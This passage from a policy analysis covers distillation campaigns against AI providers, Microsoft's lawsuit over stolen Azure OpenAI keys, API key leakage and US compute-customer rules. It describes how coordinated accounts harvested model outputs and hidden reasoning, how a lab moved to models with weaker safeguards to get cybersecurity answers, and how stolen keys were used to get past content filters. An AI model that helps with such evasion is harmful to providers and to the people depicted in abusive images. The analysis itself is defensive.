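These per-account figures are averages, and some accounts were presumably much busier than others. Only Alibaba's average, one request every 100 seconds day and night, looks high for a single customer. That rate doesn't prove copying, because a legitimate program working through a large coding task can also send hundreds of requests a day. A provider that capped every account tightly enough to stop Moonshot would lose most of the programmers who use its models legitimately.

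Anthropic gave the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning fully. Anybody might send it once, but in a copying campaign, hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

A provider can look for such groups by comparing how accounts pay, when they are active and what they ask. An invented example shows why one or two matches aren't enough. Suppose a provider has a million honest accounts, and any two of them have a 1 percent chance of matching on payment, a 1 percent chance on timing and a 1 percent chance on content. If these matches are independent, the chance that two accounts match on all three is:

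0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1 in 1,000,000

If two honest accounts have a one-in-a-million chance of matching on all three signals, then a million honest accounts, which make about 500 billion pairs, would produce roughly 500,000 accidental matches. Banning every account that matches another would therefore remove hundreds of thousands of honest accounts. The size of the matching group is much better evidence, because an honest account would match one other on average, and only about one in nine million would match ten or more.

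Real matches are not independent, however. Fifty colleagues at an insurance company may share a payment card, work the same hours and start from the same template. A large group is therefore strong evidence that the accounts belong together, but much weaker evidence of wrongdoing. The provider can then ask the group to identify itself. The insurance company can answer easily, whereas a reseller would have to invent a business that explained the requests.

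Anthropic now tries to attribute suspicious accounts to an organisation instead of banning them one at a time, and it can demand identity documents when it sees signs of resale. In February it strengthened its checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, the types that operators of fraudulent accounts had exploited most often.

An investigation may still identify only a reseller. Some of the accounts that carried Alibaba's requests also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so linking the accounts would not have been enough to tell the three companies apart. Anthropic would have needed identifying information in each customer's requests, such as the metadata it used to trace requests to DeepSeek's researchers in February.

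### Sharing what one provider has found

Each provider sees only its own part of a campaign. If a laboratory uses 300 accounts at each of three companies, each company has to find its own group of 300 and may lack the evidence that would expose it. Anthropic said in February that it was sharing technical indicators with other laboratories, cloud companies and the authorities. Indicators are details that could help others recognise the same operation, such as a network address or a distinctive pattern of requests. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google share indicators through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, according to The Next Web's *White House accuses China of industrial-scale AI model distillation*.

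Cloud companies can also help because they hold their customers' billing details and logs. In its July case, OpenAI worked with outside providers to disrupt accounts whose activity came through their services.

Anthropic says Zhipu first tried to collect cybersecurity answers from Fable 5 and gave up because of the model's safeguards. Zhipu's employees then turned to an older Claude model and another American laboratory's best model, which they judged to have weaker safeguards. Zhipu could therefore still get much of what it wanted despite the safeguards on Fable 5.

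Sharing indicators also spreads mistakes. A customer wrongly flagged by one company could lose access to three companies' models in a day and have to appeal to each one separately. It would be safer for a company that receives an indicator to investigate, and to close the account only if it finds evidence of its own.

Providers can also make the most valuable material, a model's hidden reasoning, harder to collect, whoever asks for it. In OpenAI's own test of automated attempts to recover this reasoning, the average success rate fell from 54.0 percent against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards to 0.2 percent against GPT-6.2 Astra. Real attackers may do better. Rivals can also still train on the ordinary answers, which providers have to show their customers.

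### The American government's response

On 23 April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, signed a memorandum accusing foreign entities based mainly in China of copying American models on an industrial scale. The White House promised to promote information sharing, help companies detect copying, and look for ways to hold those responsible accountable, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model ‘Exploitation’ by Chinese Rivals* (2026). The memorandum set policy but did not bind anyone outside the government. The State Department also told its diplomats to raise the issue with other countries.

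Congress considered a stronger measure, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would require the government to assess copying campaigns, publish a list of those responsible, and authorise sanctions against them, as Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* explains. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 22 April, a week after its introduction. It doesn't appear to have become law by early December.

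A public list would make an American provider's position much clearer when a listed company applied under its own name, but it would do little about a shell company or an account that an Indonesian student opened for a dollar. *AI Distillation Attacks*, from the policy institute IAPS, argued that the April memorandum needed specific accountability measures and a link to controls on advanced chips. Osmonbekov (2026) pointed out in June that existing export controls didn't cover unauthorised distillation at scale.

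On 23 July Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, said that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" where copying amounted to theft. The Entity List names foreign organisations that American exporters need a licence to supply with controlled goods. On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and CISA accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of copying American AI models. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the agencies listed which models each company had targeted. They also thought the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

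As of early December, the government does not appear to have sanctioned or listed any company for distillation, and no court appears to have ruled on these campaigns. The advisory gives some support to Anthropic's account, but it is unclear how independent that support is, because Anthropic had been sharing its findings with the authorities.

### How much rivals gain from copying

Anthropic argued in February that the Chinese laboratories' advances depend "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models. The three agencies went further in September, writing that the campaigns "form the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy, according to CyberScoop. Anthropic has an interest in this view because it has long supported export controls on chips, and strong Chinese models count against that position unless their makers copied much of the models' ability.

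Volume alone can't settle the question. If each of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges contained 2,000 tokens (an invented figure), the total would be about 302 billion, less than 1 percent of the 34 trillion tokens in the hypothetical training run used earlier to illustrate the January 2025 rule. But laboratories first pretrain a model on an enormous quantity of text to give it basic abilities, then post-train it to refine how it performs particular tasks. Three hundred billion tokens would be a small addition to pretraining but a very large one to post-training.

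Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that measures against distillation would probably slow some Chinese laboratories sooner, because such measures affect post-training for intermediate releases. Limits on computing power would matter more for the large pretraining runs behind flagship models. The Straits Times notes that distillation can preserve selected skills in a cheaper model but can't reproduce a leading model in full.

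Z.AI planned to release GLM-5.5 in November but missed the date, partly because American safeguards against distillation had become more effective, according to one unnamed person quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). This delay may be the best evidence that copying matters, though it rests on a single source. If the account is right, Z.AI had been relying considerably on answers from American models. The company evidently has ideas of its own as well, since that same week it released GLM-5.4, which it says matches models several times larger because of a new design.

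A researcher could measure the value of the answers more directly by training one copy of a student model on Claude's answers and another copy on material from elsewhere, then comparing the two. Anthropic says its own research found large gains from fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected. That finding makes it plausible that the laboratories benefited a good deal, but it can't show how much of Qwen's or Kimi's performance came from Claude.

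Claude's answers seem useful to the companies that copy them, since a company would be unlikely to send up to 3 million requests a day otherwise. But a company also needs a capable model of its own to train on those answers.

### Theft, breach of contract or ordinary practice

Fortune (2026) described a dispute in February over where illicit copying ends and standard industry practice begins. Anthropic concedes that distillation is legitimate, and developers routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models. It calls distillation illicit when it is covert, unauthorised and on an industrial scale. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that training on American models' output had become mainstream in Chinese industry. It also reported that distillation is not illegal. American laboratories are in a weak position to object on principle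 to learning from other people's work, since they trained their models on a great deal of writing without asking its authors.

Breach of contract is the easiest claim to understand. Anthropic's terms forbid what it says these laboratories did, and its regional rules exclude them as customers. But if a laboratory used a resold account, Anthropic would have to prove it and then find a court that could make the laboratory pay.

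Theft is harder to establish, because Anthropic sells Claude's answers and still has the model after a copying campaign. The claim looks stronger for hidden reasoning, which Anthropic withholds and protects, so it resembles a trade secret more than a sold answer does. Even Bessent spoke only of campaigns that "cross the line into IP theft", which implies that some do not.

The laboratories' customers may have a separate complaint. Anthropic says DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Moonshot fed Claude customer conversations containing names, email addresses and company data, and that this probably broke privacy laws and the laboratories' own terms. The customers never agreed to send their data to Anthropic, which could read enough of it to describe the surveillance footage and the database credentials.

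Fraud may be the most promising ground for a case. Anthropic says the resale networks relied on false identities, stolen payment cards and stolen API keys. Using a stolen card is illegal whatever the buyer does with the model's answers, so a court could punish it without deciding whether training on those answers is theft.

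## Microsoft's lawsuit over stolen Azure OpenAI keys

In December 2024 Microsoft sued a group it calls Storm-2139. It accused the group of stealing API keys from companies that paid for OpenAI's models on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, and selling access to people who made sexual images of celebrities. The companies were real customers that Microsoft had accepted under its own rules, and at worst some of them had been careless with their keys.

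### What a key proves

An API key is a secret string that shows the provider which account to bill, but not who sent the request. An Azure key consists of 52 random letters and numbers, according to Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025). Even if the letters are all lower case, there are 36^52, or about 8 × 10^80, possible keys, so an attacker can't realistically guess one and has to find or steal one instead.

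Before giving customers keys, Microsoft required them to provide an accurate name, location and contact details, and to meet extra eligibility criteria for the Azure OpenAI service. The stolen keys would still have worked for the thieves if Microsoft had also inspected every director's passport and traced every owner. The companies in this case presumably didn't know that anyone else was using their keys, whereas an Indonesian recruit who verifies a Claude account for a stranger knows that somebody else will use it.

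Vetting can make a stolen key more valuable. Microsoft let trusted customers loosen its content filters and some approved customers turn off the 30-day storage of requests that it used to look for abuse. A thief with one of their keys might have received the same privileges. Microsoft doesn't allege that this happened, but the risk applies to any verified access tier. This risk is a good reason for Anthropic's rule that organisations in its Specialized Access tier turn off API keys.

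### From stolen keys to named defendants

In late July 2024, Microsoft discovered that somebody was using customers' keys to generate prohibited content. It investigated and concluded that the keys had been stolen. The victims included companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey.

Microsoft says in its complaint that it doesn't know exactly how the defendants obtained all of the keys, but its blog post *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), published the same day, says that members of the group used credentials "scraped from public sources". Perhaps some keys came from public code and others from break-ins. The complaint says that at least one defendant had been active on a website that trades in information from data breaches.

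Microsoft divides the group into people who wrote the software, people who supplied access to it, and users who made the thousands of images. Three of the users listed in the complaint apparently made nothing that broke Microsoft's content rules, and Microsoft describes them as newly discovered. Microsoft first noticed the theft because of prohibited content, so someone who stole a key for ordinary work might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

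Microsoft sued ten unnamed people in a federal court in Virginia on 19 December 2024, according to CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that’s bypassing AI safety measures*. Its claims covered computer hacking, copyright, trademarks and racketeering. The hacking claim alleged that the defendants had entered Microsoft's computers without permission. The court kept the filings sealed at first, so the defendants had no warning. A judge authorised Microsoft to seize a website that the group relied on, and the filings became public on 10 January 2025, according to Grande (2025) in *Microsoft Pushes To Thwart 'Scheme' To Bypass AI Security*.

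On 27 February Microsoft named four defendants, who appeared to live in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified two people in Illinois and Florida, but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations. It said it was preparing criminal referrals to American and foreign authorities.

### What the lawsuit achieved

A court in Virginia can give orders to the American companies that keep a website reachable, even when the site's owner is in Iran and can ignore the court. Microsoft told the court that the group used web addresses ending in .org and .net, and that the organisations managing both endings are in Reston, Virginia. A judge can order such an organisation to disable an address or transfer it to Microsoft, even if nobody knows who is behind it. Lawfare's *Cybercrime Disruption through Civil Litigation and Equitable Remedies*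 describes this as Microsoft's usual method. The company maps the criminals' infrastructure, sues both known and unknown people, and asks for an urgent order to take the infrastructure away from them.

The lawsuit also helped Microsoft identify the defendants, and the company says it learned more about the operation through the first filing. Once the case became public, members of the group speculated about who the unnamed defendants were, and several suspected members emailed Microsoft's lawyers to blame someone else. One email described a service with more than 3,500 users and thefts that might be worth millions, though the sender was trying to shift blame and is a poor source for either figure. People in the group's online channels also published the lawyers' personal details.

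Microsoft presents this reaction as evidence of "a powerful deterrent impact". The reaction suggests that some members were frightened, but it is weak evidence that people stole fewer keys afterwards. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a list of the company's cases, reports that action against a seller of fraudulent accounts reduced fraudulent sign-ups by about 60 percent. Microsoft gives no such figure for Storm-2139.

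As of early December 2026, there appears to have been no public announcement of a judgment, an arrest or any recovery of money in the case. The criminal referrals may still have led to charges, since prosecutors can keep those secret. But as of July 2026, Microsoft listed arrests in Nigeria and prison sentences in Egypt that had followed two of its other lawsuits, while for Storm-2139 it listed only the seizure and disruption. The Egyptian sentences came 15 months after Microsoft acted against the group involved, whereas almost two years have passed since it sued Storm-2139.

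Microsoft could still win by default if the defendants never respond. In an earlier case, the same court granted it a default judgment and a permanent injunction against two unnamed defendants (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia, *Order*, 2021). An injunction can make it easier to seize replacement websites, but collecting money is much harder. Microsoft asked for compensatory and punitive damages, and said its losses were well over the $5,000 minimum for its hacking claim. It would have almost no chance of collecting damages in Iran. It could ask a British court to enforce an American judgment against the defendant there, but a defendant who had never taken part in the American case would have decent grounds to resist.

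An American court could most easily reach the two people in the United States. Microsoft dropped its civil claims against the one in Illinois but kept the right to sue again, so any penalty in the near future would have to come from a criminal prosecution.

Unlike a company bringing a civil claim, police can detain suspects. In August 2026 Australian police arrested two men they accuse of belonging to the cybercrime group TeamPCP, according to KrebsOnSecurity's *Two Alleged ‘TeamPCP’ Hackers Arrested in Australia* (2026). In March the group had tampered with LiteLLM, a program that connects users to more than 100 language models. The security firm CloudSEK found that the attack collected cloud keys and other secrets from more than 2,500 organisations. Some of those organisations may have guarded their keys well but lost them because they trusted popular software.

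### How often keys leak

In the best recent measurement, *Keys on Doormats*, Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) searched the home pages of about 10 million websites, as recorded in September 2025, for strings that looked like keys to 14 services. They then tested each candidate with a harmless request to the issuing company. Of 1,037 apparent OpenAI keys, 181 still worked. These working keys appeared on 256 websites, or about one site in 36,000.

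Even that low rate is enough for a thief, who can search every site automatically and needs only one working key. The true number of exposed AI keys is also higher than Demir and colleagues found, because they looked only at home pages and tested the OpenAI keys on OpenAI's own service, so they would have missed keys to the same models on Azure. Anthropic was not among the 14 services.

Figures for public code are larger but harder to interpret. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) cites a count by the security company GitGuardian of 23.8 million secrets of all kinds published on GitHub in 2024, but warns that the count doesn't show how many of the secrets worked. *Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models* (2025) repeats an older figure of 46,000 leaked OpenAI keys a month. Some of those were probably inactive, since more than four-fifths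 of the apparent OpenAI keys in the website study no longer worked.

Working keys stayed exposed for an average of 12 months across all 14 services. The researchers emailed 2,435 affected website owners and other companies, and about half of the exposed keys were gone within two weeks. But anyone who copied a key before it was removed from a web page can keep using it until the owner cancels it.

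### Making a stolen key less useful

Instead of a permanent key, a customer's program can use a temporary pass. It proves its identity to a login service to get the pass, and requests another when that one expires. Microsoft advises customers to use its login service, Entra ID, for products in regular use, or else to replace their keys regularly. But the complaint also says that keys are the default for most Azure services. A safer default would probably protect more customers than this advice, because many of them will never read it.

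Replacing a key every month would limit a leaked copy to at most a month of use, but only if the customer also fixes the leak. Many of the keys in the website study appeared only in files that software assembled automatically for publication. If that software puts the current key into a public file, it will publish next month's key too.

Tying a key to a network would probably have been more effective against Storm-2139. The customer lists the network addresses its servers use, and the provider refuses the key from any other address. A thief in another country would then have to break into one of the customer's servers to use the key. The provider can go further and tie the key to particular machines, as Anthropic could have done with its vendor's laptops. These rules suit a company with a few fixed servers, but they are inconvenient for one whose contractors work from home, and such a company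 may be tempted to approve every address.

The customer can also limit what a key does. A firm that needs only text could use a key that doesn't work with image models, and that key would have been useless to people who wanted images.

Spending limits reduce the damage after a theft. Suppose a thief gets the dental software firm's key and uses $50 worth of Azure services an hour:

| Protection | Cost of the theft | Drawback |
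|---|---|---|
| None until the bill arrives 30 days later | $36,000 | The firm learns of the theft only from the bill |
| Alert at $100 of unusual spending, read eight hours later | $500 | Somebody has to read the alert and act on it |
| Automatic cut-off at $100 of unusual spending | $100 | The firm's own product may stop working too |
| Key that expires within an hour | At most $50 | No help if the thief can obtain the next key |

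An alert is easy to justify because a false alarm takes only a few minutes to check. An automatic cut-off is riskier because, if the firm's product suddenly becomes popular, its spending will look much like theft, and the cut-off could shut down the booking system on its busiest day. A small firm that could not pay a $36,000 bill should probably accept this risk.

Automatic cancellation deals with keys that people publish by mistake. GitHub and similar sites scan code for strings that look like keys. Demir and colleagues note that Google Cloud and Azure respond to public leaks by disabling the keys, warning their owners, or both. Cancellation has to be fast because attackers also search public code. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) reports that some attackers now use AI agents for this search.

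Scanners also miss some leaks. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) explains that existing scanners don't cover plain-language instructions for AI agents or program output that an agent reads, and keys can appear in either. A scanner of public code also would not find a key stolen from a private computer, as happened in the LiteLLM attack.

### Who pays for a thief's requests

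Most Azure services charge by use, so stolen requests would normally appear on the customer's bill first. Microsoft's customer agreement makes the customer responsible for controlling its end users' access and for any use that breaks the agreement. It's debatable whether a thief counts as an end user. In its complaint, Microsoft treats the stolen services as its own loss, but it doesn't say whether it charged or refunded the customers.

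There is a good case for making the provider bear most of the cost. American law limits a consumer's liability for unauthorised use of a credit card to $50, which gives card companies a strong reason to detect fraud quickly. An AI provider can see a sudden change in a key's usage, and it decides which protections are on by default. But if the provider refunded everything, customers would have less reason to keep their keys out of public code. A reasonable compromise would make a customer who ignored basic precautions pay up to a fixed limit, and the provider pay the rest.

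A refund would not help the celebrities in the images. Microsoft can cancel a stolen key within minutes of finding it, but anyone who saved the images can still share them.

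## US rules on remote computing customers, 2021 to 2026

Microsoft voluntarily vetted its Azure OpenAI customers under its own rules. American officials have worried more about customers who rent only computing power and supply the model themselves. These customers never apply to OpenAI or Anthropic, so those companies' checks don't cover them. By December 2026 the Commerce Department had proposed requiring American cloud companies to check their customers' identities, but had apparently never finalised the requirement. It had put a different rule in force for data centres abroad.

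### Why governments looked to cloud companies

The computing power used to train leading models grew by a factor of 55 million between 2010 and 2023, according to *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023). Few developers can afford to build data centres on that scale, so most rent computing power from a handful of providers. A government can therefore ask those providers who is training a powerful model.

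Cloud companies also keep some control over the chips they rent out. They can cut off a customer within hours, whereas nobody can recall a chip once it has been exported. Selling API access differs from selling weights in much the same way.

Running a model takes far less computing power than training one. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, needs about 1,000 gigabytes of memory. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, has 80 gigabytes, so two ordinary servers with eight chips each would hold the model. At an assumed rent of $3 per chip per hour, they would cost $48 an hour. Someone renting them to run stolen or leaked weights would look like any other small customer and would fall outside a rule aimed at the largest customers.

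### The identification rule proposed in 2024

President Trump signed the first order on 19 January 2021, the day before he left office. It targeted foreign hackers who rented American servers to attack American targets and had often moved on before investigators could identify them. President Biden's AI order of October 2023, Executive Order 14110, added foreigners who rent computers to train large models. In January 2024 BIS, the export-control bureau, published a draft rule, which *New Export Control Know-Your-Customer (KYC) Requirements for IaaS Providers* (McPherson, 2024) traces to both orders.

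The draft covered "infrastructure as a service" (IaaS), in which the customer rents processors or storage and chooses what software to run. A company that only sends requests to someone else's model doesn't choose the software, so the draft would not have required OpenAI to identify its ordinary API customers.

Each provider would have needed a written identification programme scaled to its risks, as *BIS Proposes KYC and Other Cybersecurity Requirements on Cloud Services* (2024) explains. For a foreign customer, the provider would have had to identify the beneficial owners and collect a name, an address, the means and source of payment, an email address, a telephone number and the IP addresses from which the customer connected. For an American customer, it would only have had to establish that the customer and its owners were American. Providers would have had to keep the records for two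 years after an account closed, compared with five for a bank.

The draft was stricter about resellers than FATF is about correspondent banking. According to the law firm Miller & Chevalier, the draft would have let an American provider keep a foreign reseller only if the reseller ran its own identification programme, and both would have had to certify every year that they had done so. In practice, the provider would have had to police companies in countries where it may have had no staff.

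Providers and their foreign resellers would also have had to report transactions in which a foreigner trained a large model that could help in a cyberattack. Biden's order set an interim test of 10^26 operations on a sufficiently large cluster, the same number BIS later used for its control on weights. BIS could also have ordered providers to limit or cut off particular foreign customers.

Cloud companies and their trade groups objected that honest foreign customers would move to providers in other countries, that collecting so much personal data would clash with foreign privacy law, and that attackers would use false or stolen identities. Later evidence supports the last objection. An Indonesian student will verify a Claude account for three dollars, and somebody will presumably do the same for a cloud account. But a borrowed identity is much less convincing on a contract for 10,000 chips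 than on a $20 subscription, so the objection is stronger against the general identity check than against the reports on training.

The public could comment until 29 April 2024. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025, which removed the basis for the training reports. His own 2021 order appears to remain in force, but as of early December 2026 Commerce does not seem to have issued a final rule. American cloud companies therefore have no general duty to identify the people who rent their machines.

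### Egan and Heim's proposal of 2023

Janet Egan, then at the Harvard Kennedy School, and Lennart Heim of the Centre for the Governance of AI published a narrower proposal three months before the draft rule. Cloud companies would investigate only customers who rented enough computing power to train a model on the scale of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best. That threshold would have covered only a handful of models at the time. They expected the government to revise it regularly, since developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing power.

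A provider can work out from the bill whether a customer is near such a threshold. Suppose a customer rents 10,000 H100s for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. Each chip can do about 10^15 operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40 percent of that:

10^4 × 10^15 × (7.8 × 10^6) × 0.4 ≈ 3 × 10^25

Outside estimates of GPT-4's training compute are around 2 × 10^25 operations, so this customer would qualify. The provider could determine this without looking at any code or data.

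Providers would have checked customers much as banks do, collecting proof of incorporation, the names of directors, and the names, nationalities and home addresses of beneficial owners, then verifying all of this against government registers. Customers would also have stated their purpose and named anyone to whom they sublet the machines. Providers would have reported customers with warning signs, such as unclear funding or a request for far more computing power than the best current models needed, and kept records of refusals as well as sales.

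Egan and Heim admitted that a customer's stated purpose is hard to verify, partly because some cloud companies sell confidential computing, which hides the customer's work even from the provider. They suggested looking at how the customer wants its chips networked, since training a model and running one tend to need different arrangements. Customers could also split a project into pieces below the threshold, as people split cash deposits to stay under the $10,000 at which American banks must report them. Providers might detect this by sharing information, though antitrust law could stop competitors from doing so.

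The proposal did not cover running models at large scale, and it acknowledged that some small models raise concerns about chemical and biological weapons. So it would have been a reasonably good way to identify who was building the next model like GPT-4, but of little use against someone running a copy of that model.

They also concluded from the banks' history that a legal duty alone is not enough. American banks largely ignored their reporting duties until 1985, when the Bank of Boston was fined $500,000 and reporting rose sharply.

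### The rule of November 2026

The rule that did take effect regulates cloud companies indirectly, through their suppliers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) adds section 744.24 to the export regulations. A company now needs a licence to send advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, to a data centre abroad if it knows that the data centre will give companies from certain countries access to more than a set amount of computing power. These countries are Macau and the 22 under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran, Cambodia and Lebanon.

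BIS was responding to a trade that its earlier controls did not cover. Chinese companies could not buy the best chips but could apparently rent them. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading chip importers. According to WilmerHale, BIS had advised that "the service of providing computational capacity" was outside its regulations.

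BIS now also says that a 2023 rule already required a licence in some of these cases, such as when a Chinese company used more than half of a data centre's computing power. It wants companies that broke this rule to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls such claims about past deals "significant but contestable". Data centre operators that relied on the earlier advice have good reason to think BIS is treating them unfairly.

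The new control doesn't cover data centres in the United States, since chips installed there have not been exported. Under this rule, a Chinese company that can't rent 1,000 H100s in Kuala Lumpur could still rent them in Virginia. The 2024 draft would at least have required the Virginia provider to find out who its customer was, but there is still no rule for rentals in the United States.

It's also uncertain whether BIS had the power to do all this. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed the new authority. BIS seems to have a fairly strong legal case for attaching conditions to a shipment of chips, as export controls have long done. Its case is weaker when a data centre changes tenants and no chips move. BIS treats that change of use as a transfer within the country, which it can license.

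BIS seems to have been less than enthusiastic. Its announcement, Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI.)

### How much computing power is 12,000,000?

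The limit is 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance" (TPP), a measure BIS already used for single chips. To get a chip's TPP, one multiplies its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 does about 989.5 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers:

989.5 × 16 ≈ 15,832

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

With the TPP rounded to 16,000, the answer is 750. Newer chips reach the limit sooner, as these figures from National Law Review show:

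| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B200s | 2,592,000 | 5 |

Under the abandoned January 2025 rule, a customer could have bought 26,900,000 TPP a year without a licence, more than twice as much.

The limit looks strict for training but is generous for running a finished model. At 40 percent efficiency, 758 H100s running all year would do about 10^25 operations, so a training run of 10^26 would take them roughly ten years. The trillion-weight model above needs 16 chips, so 757 chips, just under the limit, could hold 47 copies of it, enough to serve thousands of people at once. The rule should make it harder for a Chinese laboratory to train its next flagship model abroad, but it would hardly hinder one that wanted to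 offer a stolen model to customers.

BIS counts data centres together if they share work as a single whole, even if only a network joins them. Otherwise an operator could stay under the limit by putting 750 H100s in each of four buildings and renting all 3,000 to one Chinese company. But the company might still rent 750 from each of four unrelated operators. Unless it linked the four sites, each operator would appear to be under the limit and wouldn't know about the other three. Egan and Heim worried about this kind of splitting, and the rule doesn't seem to give competitors a way to compare customers.

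### Whose use counts

The test is again where a company, or its ultimate parent, has its headquarters. Take a hypothetical data centre in Frankfurt that rents out 2,000 H100s:

| Customer | H100s rented | Does its use count? |
|---|---|---|
| German bank | 1,000 | No |
| German subsidiary of a Chinese carmaker | 400 | Yes, because the ultimate parent is in China |
| Irish firm training a model for a company in Shanghai | 300 | Yes, because the computing is for a Chinese company |
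| Berlin start-up whose Chinese founder lives there and owns it | 200 | No |
| Berlin start-up, 60 percent owned by a man living in Shanghai | 100 | Unclear |

On WilmerHale's reading, BIS adds up the access all the covered companies receive. In this example they have 700 chips, or about 11.1 million TPP, so the data centre stays under the limit until the carmaker asks for 58 more. If the last start-up also counts, they have 800 chips and the data centre is already over the limit.

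Lawyers' summaries differ on that last case. Most mention only headquarters and ultimate parent companies, which leaves out an individual owner in Shanghai. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) also includes businesses that individuals in the restricted countries own or control. Under the rule, data centres are certainly expected to ask about such owners, but it's less clear what follows from the answer.

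The Irish firm is the hardest to detect. It is a real Irish company with Irish owners, so it will pass every identity check, and the data centre would have to ask whom the model is for. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says the rule "looks through the direct customer" for this reason. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that existing contracts may not entitle operators to this information.

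The rule makes one exception, for systems that only rank or recommend products and content, such as those used by online shops and social networks. The data centre can't use the computing for anything else, and the arrangement must be reported to BIS. A Chinese shopping app can therefore keep using a server in Singapore to recommend products, but running a chatbot that writes about them would count towards the limit.

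### "Knowledge" and the duty to ask

Section 744.24 applies only if the exporter has "knowledge", which in export law includes awareness of a high probability. An exporter can't avoid the rule by choosing not to find out. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732* tells companies to look for "red flags", such as, according to a BIS training presentation, a customer who is reluctant to say what a product is for, has no business that needs it, or turns down routine installation and training. The presentation's advice is "Don't self-blind". LexBlog explains that an exporter that ignores such signs may face a higher penalty because BIS can treat the violation as egregious.

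A red flag ordinarily obliges the seller to make inquiries. The new rule adds that, to show it did not know of a prohibited use, a chip seller should obtain information about the data centre's checks on its customers, including whether people or companies in the restricted countries directly or indirectly own or control any of those customers. If the data centre refuses or can't answer, the law presumes that the seller knew of a prohibited use, unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping.

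This solves a problem common to the earlier cases. When Anthropic relied on a cloud platform or a customer to check the next company along, the customer risked little by giving an incomplete answer. Here, a data centre that does so can lose its chips. But the presumption works best when a data centre doesn't answer at all. One that sends a spreadsheet of European customers, including the Irish firm, has answered the question. The seller apparently doesn't have to investigate those customers itself, so it is in much the same position as a bank whose client has named only the respectable owners.

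If a seller ships without a licence, it must also tell the recipient that using the chips above the limit for restricted companies will require one, and that whoever makes that change in use must obtain it. According to another article in National Law Review (2026), the notice must tell the recipient to follow BIS's customer guidance. A notice is weaker than the signed undertaking the January 2025 rule required from some chip buyers, but it makes it hard for a data centre to claim later that it didn't know about the requirements.

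BIS had tried a similar approach earlier in 2026 for chips it was willing to license to China. The conditions, published in the Federal Register, required the recipient to use "rigorous" customer checks to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. A company in China might not turn away Chinese customers at Washington's request, and American officials would struggle to check whether it had.

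### The deadline, the records and the penalties

Data centres that were already selling this much computing power to restricted companies have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. A data centre renting 800 H100s to a Chinese company could apply for a licence, or take back 43 of the chips and stay just under the limit. BIS will decide applications case by case, so an operator can't be sure of an answer in time.

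Those that continue without a licence "face future export restrictions". WilmerHale notes that the rule doesn't identify which existing prohibition such a licence would lift, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer thinks it is unclear which arrangements qualify for the 90 days. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027, but the rule applies in the meantime.

The export regulations generally require companies to keep records of a transaction for five years. For a sale to the Frankfurt data centre, these should include the data centre's account of its customer checks, any follow-up questions and the notice. The records would help investigators, or an honest seller, show what the seller knew on the day it shipped.

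Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, a wilful violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. BIS can also bar a company from receiving American exports and impose a civil penalty of up to about $375,000 (the 2025 figure) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. For a large chip sale, the limit is twice the transaction value. At $30,000 each, 758 H100s would cost about $23 million, so the maximum civil penalty would be about $45 million. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026) reports that penalties are rising while the government's training for exporters has slowed, and that pending legislation could raise fines further. These penalties do not show how often the government catches violators, including smugglers who ignore licences altogether.

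### Whether any law makes a model provider check its API customers

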